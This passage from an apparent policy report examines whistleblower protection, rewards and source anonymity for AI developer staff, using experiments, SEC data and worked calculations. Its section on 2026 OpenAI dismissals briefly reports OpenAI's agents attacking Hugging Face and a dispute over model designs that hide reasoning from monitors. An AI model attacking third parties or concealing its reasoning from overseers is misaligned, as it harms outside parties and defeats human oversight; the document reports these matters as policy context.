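When whistleblowers were protected, 58% of reports were correct, and investigating an average report left the prosecutor 2.6 points worse off than ignoring it. A purely self-interested prosecutor who knew the odds would have investigated none of them. The subjects playing prosecutor investigated 65%, which was too many by this standard. Without protection, 71% of reports were correct and investigating one gained the prosecutor 1.3 points on average, so the subjects were right to investigate nearly all of them.

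This calculation uses the published parameters and counts only the prosecutors' own points. Prosecutors may also have wanted to help the third party, who got 20 points back when an investigation found misbehaviour. A prosecutor who valued the third party's points at a little under a quarter of their own would break even at 58%. Subjects who gave away more in a separate sharing game did investigate more reports, though Mechtenberg and colleagues saw no clear pattern in the effects of personal characteristics overall.

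The sums were also too small to influence anyone's behavior much. The 2.6 points were worth about 17 cents, and the experimenters paid for only three of the 30 rounds. Still, when reporters were protected, the share of reports that prosecutors investigated was 12 percentage points lower in the last ten rounds than in the first 20. The drop was only weakly significant, but it is what one would expect if prosecutors were learning that many of these reports were false.

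### Protection that depends on the outcome

Two further sets of rules made protection harder to get. One protected employees only if they reported and the prosecutor then investigated. The other also required the investigation to confirm the misbehaviour. Under both, the employer learned about the report only if the prosecutor investigated.

Requiring confirmation removed the reason to file a false report, and most false reports disappeared. When there was no misbehaviour, 19% of low-productivity employees reported, down from 72% when an investigation alone was enough. Among high-productivity employees, the share fell from 27% to 5%. True reports remained common, at 92% and 80%. Informativeness rose from 54% to 76%.

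Prosecutors investigated 79% of reports under both rules. At 76%, a self-interested prosecutor should investigate every time, so Mechtenberg and colleagues have good grounds for saying that prosecutors responded too little in that case. At 54%, the same prosecutor should never investigate. Prosecutors also investigated more often under that rule than under automatic protection (79% compared with 65%), perhaps because they knew that refusing would leave the employee unprotected.

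Compared with no protection, outcome-based protection produced more true reports and slightly fewer false ones, and employers with low-productivity employees misbehaved about 19 percentage points less often. But the share of misbehaviour that went undetected, calculated from the published rates, was still about a third, much the same as without protection, because prosecutors ignored a fifth of the reports.

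Mechtenberg and colleagues do not recommend the rule as policy. In the laboratory, an investigation settles the matter at once, but a real whistleblower may have to wait years for protection. They cite Heinisch, a German geriatric nurse who truthfully reported her employer. Several German courts refused to reverse her dismissal before the European Court of Human Rights ruled in her favor.

Employees in the game knew for certain whether the employer had misbehaved, but AI staff may not. Suppose an engineer correctly thinks there is a 60% chance that a developer has broken its own safety framework. If the regulator investigates 79% of reports and never makes a mistake, the engineer has a 47% chance of being protected. Most people would want better odds before risking their job, even though a regulator would probably want to hear from someone who is 60% sure. Under outcome-based protection,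 an insider can also go unprotected because of the regulator's failings, such as a lack of staff who can understand the evidence.

### Removing the motive to seek shelter

Low-productivity employees in the basic game had an unusually strong motive to lie, since silence almost guaranteed dismissal. In the last two sets of rules, Mechtenberg and colleagues made replacements no more productive than these employees, so employers no longer gained by dismissing them. Without whistleblower protection, employers dismissed only 18% of silent low-productivity employees under these rules, compared with 97% in the basic game.

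False reports were rare without protection, at 6% for low-productivity employees and 5% for high-productivity employees. With protection, the rates rose to 61% and 48%. Protection also raised the share of misbehaviour that was truthfully reported, from about half to more than 90%. Prosecutors again investigated a smaller share of reports under protection, 65% instead of 94%.

This time protection seems to have deterred some misbehaviour. Employers with low-productivity employees misbehaved in 32% of rounds with protection and 50% without it. For employers with high-productivity employees, the rate fell from 44% to 37% with protection, but that drop could be due to chance. The published rates imply that prosecutors missed about 37% or 38% of misbehaviour both with and without protection, so less went undetected with protection because less occurred.

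The table compares the six sets of rules. The informativeness figures in the last two rows and all the gains from investigating are calculated from the published rates and payoffs.

| Who has protection | Reports that were right | Prosecutor's gain from investigating an average report, in points | Reports investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 71% | +1.3 | 93% |
| Anyone who reports | 58% | −2.6 | 65% |
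| Anyone whose report the prosecutor investigates | 54% | −3.8 | 79% |
| Anyone whose report an investigation confirms | 76% | +2.8 | 79% |
| Nobody, with less productive replacements | 89% | +6.7 | 94% |
| Anyone who reports, with less productive replacements | 47% | −5.9 | 65% |

Prosecutors seem to have responded more to whether protection existed than to how often reports were right. Without protection, they investigated nearly every report, whether 71% or 89% were right. With protection, they investigated between 65% and 79%, although the share that were right ranged from 47% to 76%. They seem to have discounted any report from someone who might gain by sending it, by roughly the same amount each time. This supports part of what Mechtenberg and colleagues suspect, but under three of the four rules with protection, prosecutors still investigated more than their own interest justified.

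Officials could easily make the same mistake. After a new whistleblower law passes, they might become more sceptical of every report because they have heard that disgruntled staff use the law to protect themselves, without checking how many of the reports they receive turn out to be right.

### Stakes and staff

The two-thirds threshold comes from the payoffs the experimenters chose. The prosecutor lost 20 points on a wasted investigation, while a successful one left the prosecutor only 10 points better off than doing nothing. A regulator worried about a catastrophe should accept much worse odds. In the earlier example of a safe or dangerous model, the regulator's threshold was only 25%. For that regulator, reports under all six sets of rules would be worth investigating, and protection would clearly help because it brings in reports of misbehaviour that would otherwise stay hidden.

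Some real reports would fail the test used in the laboratory but pass this one. Bigus and Momsen cite a finding that 31% of external whistleblower reports about financial misconduct at listed American companies between 2004 and 2014 were substantiated (237 of 770). The share of sound reports may be higher, since investigators can fail to prove misconduct that occurred.

But a regulator can only act on reports that are likely to be right if it has the staff to investigate them. In every 100 rounds of the basic game, employees sent 39 reports without protection, and 28 were right. With protection they sent 75, and about 43 were right. Suppose the prosecutors could carry out only 35 investigations and couldn't tell which reports were more likely to be right. They would find about 25 cases of misbehaviour without protection and 20 with it. With protection, they would need about 48 investigations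 to find the 28 cases that employees reported without it. An understaffed regulator could therefore catch less misbehaviour after a protection law than before.

Cheaper checks would help more than almost anything else. If an investigation in the game had cost 5 points instead of 20, the threshold would have fallen from two thirds to one sixth. Real regulators can often start with much less than a full investigation, such as asking the developer for one test log. Unlike the laboratory investigations, such a check will sometimes miss the truth, but it could be enough to decide which reports deserve more work.

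### Effects on trust at work

Protection may also change how managers treat their staff. *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection* (Wallmeier, 2023) tested this with 147 students in Hamburg. In the experiment, a manager can embezzle 50 points, which makes a third party lose 90. The employee sees this and can report it. Every report leads to an investigation, in which the manager loses 10 points and is fined another 60 if they embezzled.

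The manager and the employee then play a trust game. The manager can send the employee up to 60 points, which the experimenter triples, and the employee chooses how many to return. For example, if the manager sends 20, the employee receives 60 and can return 30, which leaves both better off. A manager who distrusts the employee or wants revenge can instead take up to 30 of the employee's points.

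Wallmeier compared two kinds of protection. With immunity, the manager can't take points from an employee who reported. With anonymity, the manager doesn't learn about the report until after deciding how much to send or take.

| | Neither | Immunity | Anonymity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who would report real embezzlement | 72% | 87% | 84% | 89% |
| Employees who would report when there was none | 13% | 31% | 22% | 54% |
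| Managers who embezzled | 41% | 24% | 32% | 8% |
| Rounds with a report | 40% | 46% | 39% | 58% |
| Managers who sent the employee points | 30% | 26% | 34% | 17% |

Immunity significantly increased both true and false reports and reduced embezzlement. With anonymity alone, there were also more reports of both kinds and less embezzlement, but these differences could be due to chance. Combining the two almost eliminated embezzlement, and employees reported every remaining case.

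In this game, protection worked as legislators hope, probably because every report led to an investigation. Managers could therefore expect a fine whenever an employee reported them truthfully. In Mechtenberg and colleagues' game, prosecutors could choose whether to investigate and ignored a third of the reports, so employers had much less to fear. The games differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

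This success also made the reports much less informative. With both protections, managers embezzled in 8% of rounds and employees reported in 58%, so only about one report in seven was right. A self-interested prosecutor in the other experiment would ignore reports like these, and managers could then safely embezzle again. A regulator should be careful about judging a disclosure channel by its share of confirmed reports. The share may be low because staff are abusing the channel, or because developers are behaving better out of fear of being reported.

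Adding immunity to anonymity also made managers less cooperative, halving the share who sent points from 34% to 17%. Wallmeier argues that employees who keep quiet about embezzlement signal loyalty to the manager, and that they can no longer do so once managers stop embezzling. Consistent with this, managers sent points more often after their embezzlement had gone unreported.

There is little reason to regret losing that kind of trust, since it rests on covering up a theft. It was also misplaced, because employees who had kept quiet were no more generous when it was their turn to return points. The evidence for a wider loss of trust is weak. Every group played the rounds without immunity first, so managers may have become warier through experience, and only 19 managers played the anonymous versions. Even so, most insiders appear to raise concerns internally first, and if legal protection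 made managers more guarded with their engineers, some of those conversations might not happen.

### What follows for a standard of reasonable belief

The automatic protection in the main experiment represents laws that protect whistleblowers who reasonably believe their claims, assuming that every report meets this test. Mechtenberg and colleagues justify the assumption by arguing that allegations often involve complex inside information, so a claim without merit may still look reasonable. Allegations about AI safety fit this description well.

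But employees who filed false reports in the game knew that nothing had happened. Laws that require reasonable belief don't protect such people if someone can show what they knew. The experiment is best read as a warning about a standard that nobody enforces, and is less relevant to one that requires people to explain why they believe what they report.

The experiment also made false reporting unusually easy. Under automatic protection, employers dismissed at most 1% of high-productivity employees who stayed silent, so these employees had almost nothing to gain from a false report. They still reported falsely in 38% of the cases without misbehaviour in the basic game and in 48% in the later version. Mechtenberg and colleagues expect fewer false reports in practice, because real whistleblowers face risks that the game left out, such as worse job prospects and the disapproval of colleagues.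 An engineer in a small field, where people know each other and other labs are hiring, has little reason to invent a safety violation to keep one job.

The personal risks of reporting are a poor way to screen out false reports, because people who make accurate reports face them too. An effective whistleblower law reduces these risks, so it may also lead to some false reports that the risks would have deterred.

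Asking for evidence is a better way to filter out false reports. Employees in the game could not say what they had seen, so a report from someone who had watched the employer misbehave looked the same as one from someone who wanted to keep a job. A real insider can give details that an investigator can check, which makes a false report riskier. If laws protected people who report what they reasonably believe, and officials asked them all what that belief was based on, this could discourage the worst false reports without making honest people wait for protection until an investigation proves them right.

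This would help less with sincere but mistaken reports, because an evaluator who misreads an ambiguous result can give dates and file names as precisely as one who reads it correctly. The experiment did not include such reports, since its employees always knew the truth.

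## What does reporting cost an AI employee, and can rewards offset it?

An engineer who reports an AI developer can lose their job, shares worth millions of dollars and their reputation in a small field. A reward set as a percentage of the developer's fine could cover these losses if the fine grows with the company's revenue. California's fines are too small for this, and if the developer has broken no law, there is no fine to fund a reward.

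### What an employee can lose

Dismissal costs an AI researcher much more than a salary. Developers pay staff partly in equity that vests, or becomes the employee's own, over several years, and people who leave early lose whatever hasn't vested. Shares in a private company are also hard to sell, so an employee can hold valuable shares and still struggle to pay a lawyer. Even vested shares may be at risk, as Kokotajlo's dispute with OpenAI showed.

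Competition for researchers has increased what an AI employee could lose by reporting. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, cite Altman's claim that Meta offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. They take this as a sign of what a whistleblower might give up. The same competition should help a dismissed researcher find work, unless other developers see them as a leaker. People in the industry know each other well, so such a reputation would spread quickly.

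Foreign staff can also lose the right to stay in the country. In the United States, an H-1B visa depends on an employer's sponsorship, and a holder who loses their job generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave. A retaliation claim takes far longer to resolve. Beri and Baker suggest offering S visas, which the US reserves for informants and witnesses, but mainly to attract reports from people abroad.

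A developer can also threaten to sue over trade secrets or a confidentiality agreement. Even a weak case is expensive to defend, and the employee may have to defend it without a salary.

### The OpenAI dismissals

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

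The Journal's fuller account, published in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, begins with a dispute over model design. Current models write out much of their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read this text for signs of misbehaviour. During the summer, Balesni urged OpenAI to join other developers in rejecting designs that would hide the reasoning. He says he also gave a version without company secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it. METR later hired Greenblatt to help with the Hugging Face inquiry.

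On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak investigation. Its security staff asked the three researchers and others to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had set their chats with Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the article.

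OpenAI says it dismissed the three safety researchers for breaking clear rules on sensitive information. In a 9 October statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, which it did not link to METR or the Hugging Face attack. It has not said publicly what the misconduct was.

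The researchers say they never received a written explanation. Korbak says a manager told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, though communicating with METR was his job. He believes he was really fired for warning for months about losing the ability to monitor what agents think, according to Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem. She also said staff did not have approval to use Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

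Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said on the day of the first report that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers", according to Common Dreams. It is unclear from the public evidence whether he was right. A company may have good reasons for keeping an employment matter private, but its silence also leaves other staff guessing what could put their jobs at risk. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns.

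OpenAI kept working with outside evaluators. Later in October it said that researchers from METR and Redwood had assessed its safety systems from inside the company in a pilot project, but METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. Anthropic announced a similar arrangement with METR and told its staff which subjects to withhold, including model architectures. Such clear rules would make disputes like Korbak's less likely.

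None of the three says they went to a regulator, and the law treats going to a regulator very differently from talking to an outside evaluator. Suppose an employee in California has a log showing that the company broke its safety framework. If they send it to the Attorney General, state law forbids the company to punish them, and federal law gives them immunity for disclosing trade secrets. If they send the same log to METR, neither protection clearly applies, because METR is neither a government agency nor the employee's lawyer. They must rely on the company's permission to share, and the two may later disagree about what it covered.

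SB 53 protects some concerns raised inside the company. A dismissed researcher could try to show that a warning about models that can't be monitored met the law's test for catastrophic risk and led to the dismissal. If the company could point to a breach of its rules on handling information, it could easily argue that the breach was the reason.

### Thirty whistleblowers

Three dismissals at one company cannot show how often whistleblowers suffer. Beri and Baker drew a random sample of 30 cases from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Beri and Baker used interviews and press reports to fill in 58 fields for each case, and left a field blank when the evidence was poor, so they give many results as ranges in which the lower figure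 counts only the clear cases.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| At least partly moral motive | At least 87% |
| Apparent grudge | At least 33% |
| Financial motive | 27% |
| Retaliation of any kind | 57–67% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Damage to career | 43–57% |
| Benefit to career | 17–30% |
| Deterred by fear of retaliation | 43–83% |
| Deterred by social pressure | 47–77% |
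| Deterred by doubt that anyone would act | 40–83% |

Doubt that anyone would act on a report was about as common as fear of retaliation. A regulator that protects its sources but rarely follows up on their reports would remove only one of these obstacles.

The sample consists of famous people whose reports succeeded, as Beri and Baker acknowledge. Retaliation makes a better news story, so the sample may overstate how often it happens. The sample also leaves out everyone who stayed silent out of fear, so it probably understates how often fear matters. The percentages may not apply to AI developers, because 43% of the cases concern government bodies and the most common field is intelligence.

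The finding on moral motives needs the most care because only four of the 30 whistleblowers used a legal route that could have paid them. Most people who would have reported for money had no reason to come forward, so few were likely to be in the sample. The 87% figure shows that conscience can be enough for some people, but not how many more would report if offered a reward.

### Why motives matter to the design

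*An Economic Model of Whistle-Blower Policy* (Heyes and Kapur, 2009) shows that the best policy depends on why people report. For example, suppose three engineers know that their company skipped a safety test, and each expects reporting to cost them $500,000.

The first engineer wants the danger fixed and would give up $1 million for that. If the regulator acts on 20% of reports, reporting is worth $200,000 to this engineer, who stays silent. If the regulator acts on 60%, it is worth $600,000, and the engineer reports. The second wants a clear conscience and cares little about what the regulator does, so the most useful step is to reduce the cost of reporting. The third wants to hurt a manager. Larger fines attract this engineer, who may report even when no one skipped the test.

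A regulator that mostly hears from people like the first engineer should therefore fund investigators before rewards. Beri and Baker's cases give this some support, since moral motives and doubts about follow-up are both common in them. But their data cannot distinguish people who want a danger fixed from people who want to clear their conscience.

Rewards can still matter to all three engineers, because money offsets what an employee loses by reporting, whatever the motive. In Givati's 2016 model of whistleblower rewards, as Beri and Baker describe it, the best reward rises with what the company expects to gain by breaking the law and what the employee expects to lose by reporting it. Both are large at AI developers. The reward also has to stay below the fine. Otherwise, a company and an employee could arrange a violation and split the difference between the reward and the fine.

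False reports limit what rewards can achieve. Suppose a company would gain $30 million by breaking a rule and the fine is $100 million. If guilty companies are fined half the time and innocent ones 5% of the time, breaking the rule raises the chance of a fine by 45 percentage points. That adds $45 million in expected fines, so the company does better by complying. Now suppose rewards bring in many more reports, and a careless regulator ends up fining 60% of guilty companies and 40% of innocent ones. Breaking the rule then adds only $20 million in expected fines, so the company does better by breaking it, even though guilty companies are fined more often than before.

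Wu's *AI Whistleblowers* (2025), the only other paper devoted to AI whistleblower policy that Beri and Baker knew of, is also theoretical. The case for rewards in the AI industry therefore still relies mostly on evidence from other industries.

### What happens when regulators pay

In laboratory experiments, rewards generally produce more reports. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, in *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), studied employees who could report a fraud that benefited their firm at the public's expense. Rewards made reporting significantly more likely. Expecting to be judged by others also encouraged reporting when the public could see the harm, but discouraged it when the public could not. This deterrent effect is worrying for AI staff, who often want to report harm that nobody has seen yet. In another experiment, Schmolke and Utikal found that people were more willing to report when they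 were rewarded for it or fined for staying silent.

Field evidence also suggests that rewards encourage reporting. Dyck, Morse and Zingales, in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), studied frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in healthcare, where the government is a major customer and people who report fraud against it can claim part of the money recovered. They exposed 14% in industries without such rewards. Healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may explain only part of the gap.

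The SEC runs the whistleblower programme that AI proposals most often copy. It pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected when their original information leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million. The table combines figures from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) and Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026); the total number of tips for 2024 comes from Beri and Baker.

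| Fiscal year | Tips | Tips from two prolific senders | Tips from everyone else | People awarded money | Total awarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 24,980 | Over 14,000 | About 11,000 | 47 | Over $255 million |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | About 12,000 | About 15,000 | 48 | Over $60 million |
| 2026 | About 26,000 | – | – | 65 | Over $158 million |

The same two people sent more than half of all tips to the SEC in 2024 and almost half in 2025. Without them, the number of tips was about 11,000 in both 2023 and 2024, as Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out* pointed out, so the apparent surge in 2024 came from these two people. Their tips should be excluded before the totals are used to show that rewards attract tips, or that they attract worthless ones.

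The ratio of 47 awards to 24,980 tips, about 0.2%, also doesn't measure a tip's chance of success, because people who receive awards usually sent their tips years earlier, and many sound tips lead to sanctions too small to qualify. Still, awards are clearly rare, and the amounts vary a lot. The average fell from about $5.4 million in 2024 to $1.3 million in 2025, then rose to $2.4 million in 2026. Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, writing for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, thought the agency was still less generous than in the programme's best years.

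Future awards may also shrink because enforcement has declined. Legal 500 reports that the penalties and repayments the SEC obtained fell from $17.9 billion in 2025 to $1.1 billion in 2026, and that the number of enforcement actions fell by 24%. When an award is a share of a fine, what an employee receives for reporting today depends on how strict the regulator is several years from now.

The programme does show that rewards can buy a regulator more than the first tip. In one 2025 case, a whistleblower explained complicated transactions to SEC staff, helped them prepare subpoenas, and identified witnesses and documents. An AI regulator with few engineers would need such help even more. But that whistleblower had received nothing by the time of the SEC's order, because the agency had not yet collected any money.

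### A break-even calculation

Neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act offers rewards, but a simple calculation shows what the SEC's percentages would be worth under their fines. Suppose an engineer has four years of equity left to vest, at $500,000 a year, and reporting brings a 50% chance of losing it all. The expected loss is $1 million. Suppose also that the report is well documented and has a 20% chance of leading to a fine that the regulator collects. The engineer breaks even if

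20% × award = 50% × $2 million,

so the award has to be at least $5 million. The table applies this to a developer with an annual turnover of $5 billion.

| Fine | Award at 10% to 30% | Expected value to the engineer | Covers the expected loss of $1 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million, California's maximum for one violation | $0.1–0.3 million | $0.02–0.06 million | No |
| $10 million, the maximum for ten violations | $1–3 million | $0.2–0.6 million | No |
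| $15 million, a tenth of the EU maximum | $1.5–4.5 million | $0.3–0.9 million | No |
| $150 million, the EU maximum of 3% of turnover | $15–45 million | $3–9 million | Yes |

If the reward is 30% of the fine, the engineer breaks even with a fine of about $17 million, or 0.33% of turnover. If it is 10%, the fine has to reach $50 million, or 1% of turnover. A share of a European fine could therefore offset the engineer's risk even if the fine were below the maximum, though not if it were only a token amount.

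Beri and Baker suggest giving AI whistleblowers more than the SEC's 30% if fines are not high enough. With a single California fine, a larger share would still not offset the engineer's expected loss. Even if the engineer received the whole $1 million, the reward's expected value would be $200,000, a fifth of that loss. Under the SEC's rules, the engineer would get no reward, because the fine would have to exceed $1 million.

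The award needed depends heavily on the two probabilities. If the chance of a collected fine is 2% instead of 20%, the engineer needs $50 million instead of $5 million, more than 30% of even the largest European fine in the table. If the chance of a fine stays at 20% but good legal protection cuts the chance of losing the equity from 50% to 10%, the award needed falls from $5 million to $1 million. Protection and rewards can therefore partly replace each other, and a state that can't impose large fines gets more from protection than from rewards.

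The calculation leaves out lost salary, legal fees, visa problems and years of waiting, all of which would raise the award needed. It also treats the engineer as indifferent to risk, although most people would not trade $1 million for a one-in-five chance of $5 million. But an engineer with a strong moral motive would report for less, because the reward would only have to make the sacrifice bearable.

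### Dangers that lead to no fine

A reward set as a percentage of the fine pays nothing when a developer lawfully releases a dangerous model, because there is no fine. An evaluator who warns the Attorney General about such a model still bears the same risks but gets no reward.

Percentage awards can also fail when the law does apply. Suppose an evaluator warns a regulator in May that the company is about to skip a test its framework requires before a June release. An official calls, the company runs the test, and nobody breaks the law. The evaluator earns nothing, but could have claimed a share of the fine by waiting until July to report a completed violation. The SEC discourages waiting by reducing awards for unreasonable delay, as it did eight times in 2025, but that rule does not pay anyone for preventing a violation.

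Employees often cannot tell in advance whether a danger will lead to a fine. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under a general law against unfair and fraudulent business practices, according to L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the company had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. An engineer who saw that environment in June might reasonably have thought it reckless but legal. Bonta's office said OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions, and asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. Current and former staff are most likely to have it, but they would have to weigh the risks of coming forward without knowing whether the court will find that OpenAI broke the law.

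A regulator could instead pay a fixed sum for a useful warning, or replace the equity that a whistleblower loses. The SEC already pays awards from a common fund, which it finances with sanctions from many cases. The fund held about $319 million at the end of September 2025. A similar fund could pay for warnings that produce no fine. Officials would have to decide which warnings deserved the money without a court's finding to rely on, which would be hardest when experts disagreed about the danger.

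### False claims and moral motives

Opponents worry that rewards attract liars and discourage people who act from conscience. Beri and Baker argue that the number of false reports does not matter for compliance as long as few of them succeed. A reward paid only for a confirmed violation also gives people less reason to lie than the automatic job protection in Mechtenberg and colleagues' experiment.

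That answer is only partly convincing, because large awards can make very unlikely claims worth sending. If a false report has a one-in-1,000 chance of winning $15 million, its expected value is $15,000 to someone who can write it in an evening and send it without risk. The regulator must find the honest engineer's report among the false ones. Beri and Baker themselves cite complaints that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sift tens of thousands of tips a year, and the AI Office's evaluation unit is about the same size.

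Regulators have several ways to limit the problem. The SEC can permanently bar people who make three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five in 2025. The bar applies to award claims, so it does not necessarily stop someone from sending thousands of tips. An AI regulator could do more by limiting awards to people who had access to the information through their work and gave details that officials could check. This would exclude most speculators with little burden on insiders. Beri and Baker also suggest that auditors might receive smaller awards, since finding violations is already their job. The same reasoning could apply to outside evaluators, though a developer can stop hiring an evaluator that reports it.

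The second worry is that payment crowds out moral motives, so that people who would have reported out of duty don't when reporting looks like a way to get rich. Butler and colleagues found no substantial effect of this kind. Beri and Baker, citing Wallmeier's review of the experiments, describe the evidence as conflicting. They also cite a 2010 study by Kesselheim and colleagues of 26 people who had reported pharmaceutical companies under a law that entitled them to 15% to 25% of the money recovered. These people still named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives. But they were describing their own motives, and the study could not include anyone whom the prospect of payment had deterred from reporting.

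Crowding out may be a greater risk among AI safety staff than among workers in most industries, because many of them took their jobs out of concern about the technology and would hate colleagues to think they had sold a secret. A developer's lawyers would also use the prospect of a large award to attack a witness's credibility. Compensating employees only for lost equity should reduce both problems compared with paying them a share of a $150 million fine, because they would not profit from reporting.

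## How can a regulator act on a report without exposing its source?

Suppose only four people at a developer know that its new model failed a safety test. One of them reports this anonymously to a regulator through an encrypted form. Two weeks later, inspectors ask the company for the records of that test. The company can now infer that one of the four spoke, no matter how well the form hid the sender's identity.

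In security research, a source's anonymity set is the group of people who could plausibly be the source. For Edward Snowden, who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency in 2013, the set was tens of thousands of technical staff. Most whistleblowers have a far smaller one. *Snitches Get Stitches* (Ahmed-Rengers, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) reviewed cases published by Public Concern at Work, a British charity, and found that the set was usually small and sometimes contained only one person. Anonymity software does little to protect these people. A regulator can protect them better by changing when and why it inspects, so that an inspection no longer proves that anyone reported.

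### Why a regulator that acts only on reports may hear nothing

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, analyse this problem as a game with three players: a regulator, a company that may misbehave, and an insider who sees whether it does. The fullest account is in an earlier version, *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (2014). Applied to an AI developer, the game runs as follows:

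1. The regulator commits itself to investigating a certain share of cases in which the insider reports misconduct, and a certain share of cases in which the insider does not.
2. The developer decides whether to misbehave. It also lets the insider know how it will retaliate if an investigation comes.
3. The insider sees what the developer did and sends the regulator a "yes" or a "no", which the developer cannot see.
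4. The regulator investigates or doesn't, and the developer carries out its threat if it has to.

The developer can't see the insider's message, so it can only punish the insider when an investigation happens. If the regulator investigates every report and nothing else, the developer can keep the insider silent by threatening punishment after any investigation. No investigation then follows, and because the developer never has to carry out the threat, it can make the threat as severe as it likes.

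Investigations without a report make the threat expensive. Some of them will reach a developer whose insider kept quiet, and the developer must then punish someone who did what it wanted. It may lose a good engineer or face a lawsuit. (The model assumes that the developer keeps its word, since otherwise nobody would fear its threats.)

In the 2014 version's example, the developer gains 5 from misbehaving, loses 10 if it is guilty and investigated, and loses 20 for each unit of harm it inflicts on the insider. The insider values an investigation of a guilty developer at 4 units after reporting it and at 1 after staying silent, so a threat of slightly more than 4 units is enough to silence the insider. The table shows how much the developer would lose on average by misbehaving and silencing the insider if the regulator investigated every report.

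| Cases investigated without a report | Developer's expected cost | Does misbehaving pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | Yes |
| 1% | 0.9 | Yes |
| 3% | 2.8 | Yes |
| 6% | 5.6 | No |

The developer breaks even when the regulator investigates about 5.4% of the cases without a report. The regulator would need to investigate only 5.2% of them if it also ignored half of the reports it received, because an investigation would then be weaker evidence that someone had reported. In this example the saving is too small to justify ignoring reports. The percentages depend entirely on the invented payoffs, but with other payoffs too, a regulator that responds too strongly to reports will stop getting them.

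A real developer rarely needs to state the threat, because staff who have watched colleagues lose their jobs can work it out.

Few reports may therefore mean that a developer has frightened its staff into silence. Chassang and Padró i Miquel proved that, when the regulator knows nothing about the people involved, any rate of complaints is compatible with any rate of misconduct, from none to universal. A 2002 study found that 99.1% of feedback ratings on the auction site eBay were positive, which Chassang and Padró i Miquel attribute to users' fear of retaliation.

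Chassang and Padró i Miquel also cite a case from British accounting. Until 2004 the Financial Reporting Review Panel investigated listed companies' accounts only when someone complained. The people most likely to notice bad accounts are a company's own auditors, so a company under investigation could infer that its auditor had probably complained. The panel then began to review between 180 and 270 companies a year whether or not anyone had complained. Complaints rose from an average of 4 a year between 1999 and 2004 to 50 a year between 2005 and 2011. European accounting standards were changing at the same time, so they treat the case as only suggestive.

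### Hiding a report among inspections

Suppose an employer thinks there is a 10% chance that someone has reported a particular matter. If the regulator inspects only after reports, an inspection raises the employer's estimate to 100%.

Suppose the regulator inspects after 80% of reports and in 20% of cases without one. If 100 of 1,000 cases involve a report, the regulator carries out 80 inspections after reports and 180 in the other 900 cases. An employer that is inspected should therefore put the chance of a report at 80 in 260, or 31%. If four people are equally suspect, each has about an 8% chance of being the source, compared with 25% if the regulator inspected only after reports.

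| Reports inspected | Other cases inspected | Inspections per 1,000 cases | Inspections without a report | Reports left uninspected | Employer's belief after an inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 100% | 5% | 145 | 45 | 0 | 69% |
| 100% | 25% | 325 | 225 | 0 | 31% |
| 80% | 20% | 260 | 180 | 20 | 31% |
| 40% | 10% | 130 | 90 | 60 | 31% |

The employer's belief depends only on the ratio between the two inspection rates, which is 4 to 1 in the last three rows. Chassang and Padró i Miquel call this ratio the information content of intervention. Lowering the ratio by adding randomness is a form of garbling.

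The 180 inspections without a report take a lot of staff time, about three and a half years of work if each takes one official a week. Some will find problems that nobody reported, but a regulator that cared only about finding problems would spend the time elsewhere.

The cover is also thinner than 31% suggests in several situations:

- The employer may already be suspicious. If it puts the chance of a report at 50% because one of the four had argued with a manager about the test, an inspection raises this to 80%.
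- Repeated inspections are revealing. If the regulator draws again at the same rates while the report is still open, a second inspection raises the employer's belief from 31% to 64%. One draw should therefore decide the matter.
- The inspections must look alike. A routine visit about data protection gives no cover to one that asks for the results of a cyberattack test in March. Inspectors could instead ask every developer they visit for a full list of its tests and the raw results, and find the March test among them.

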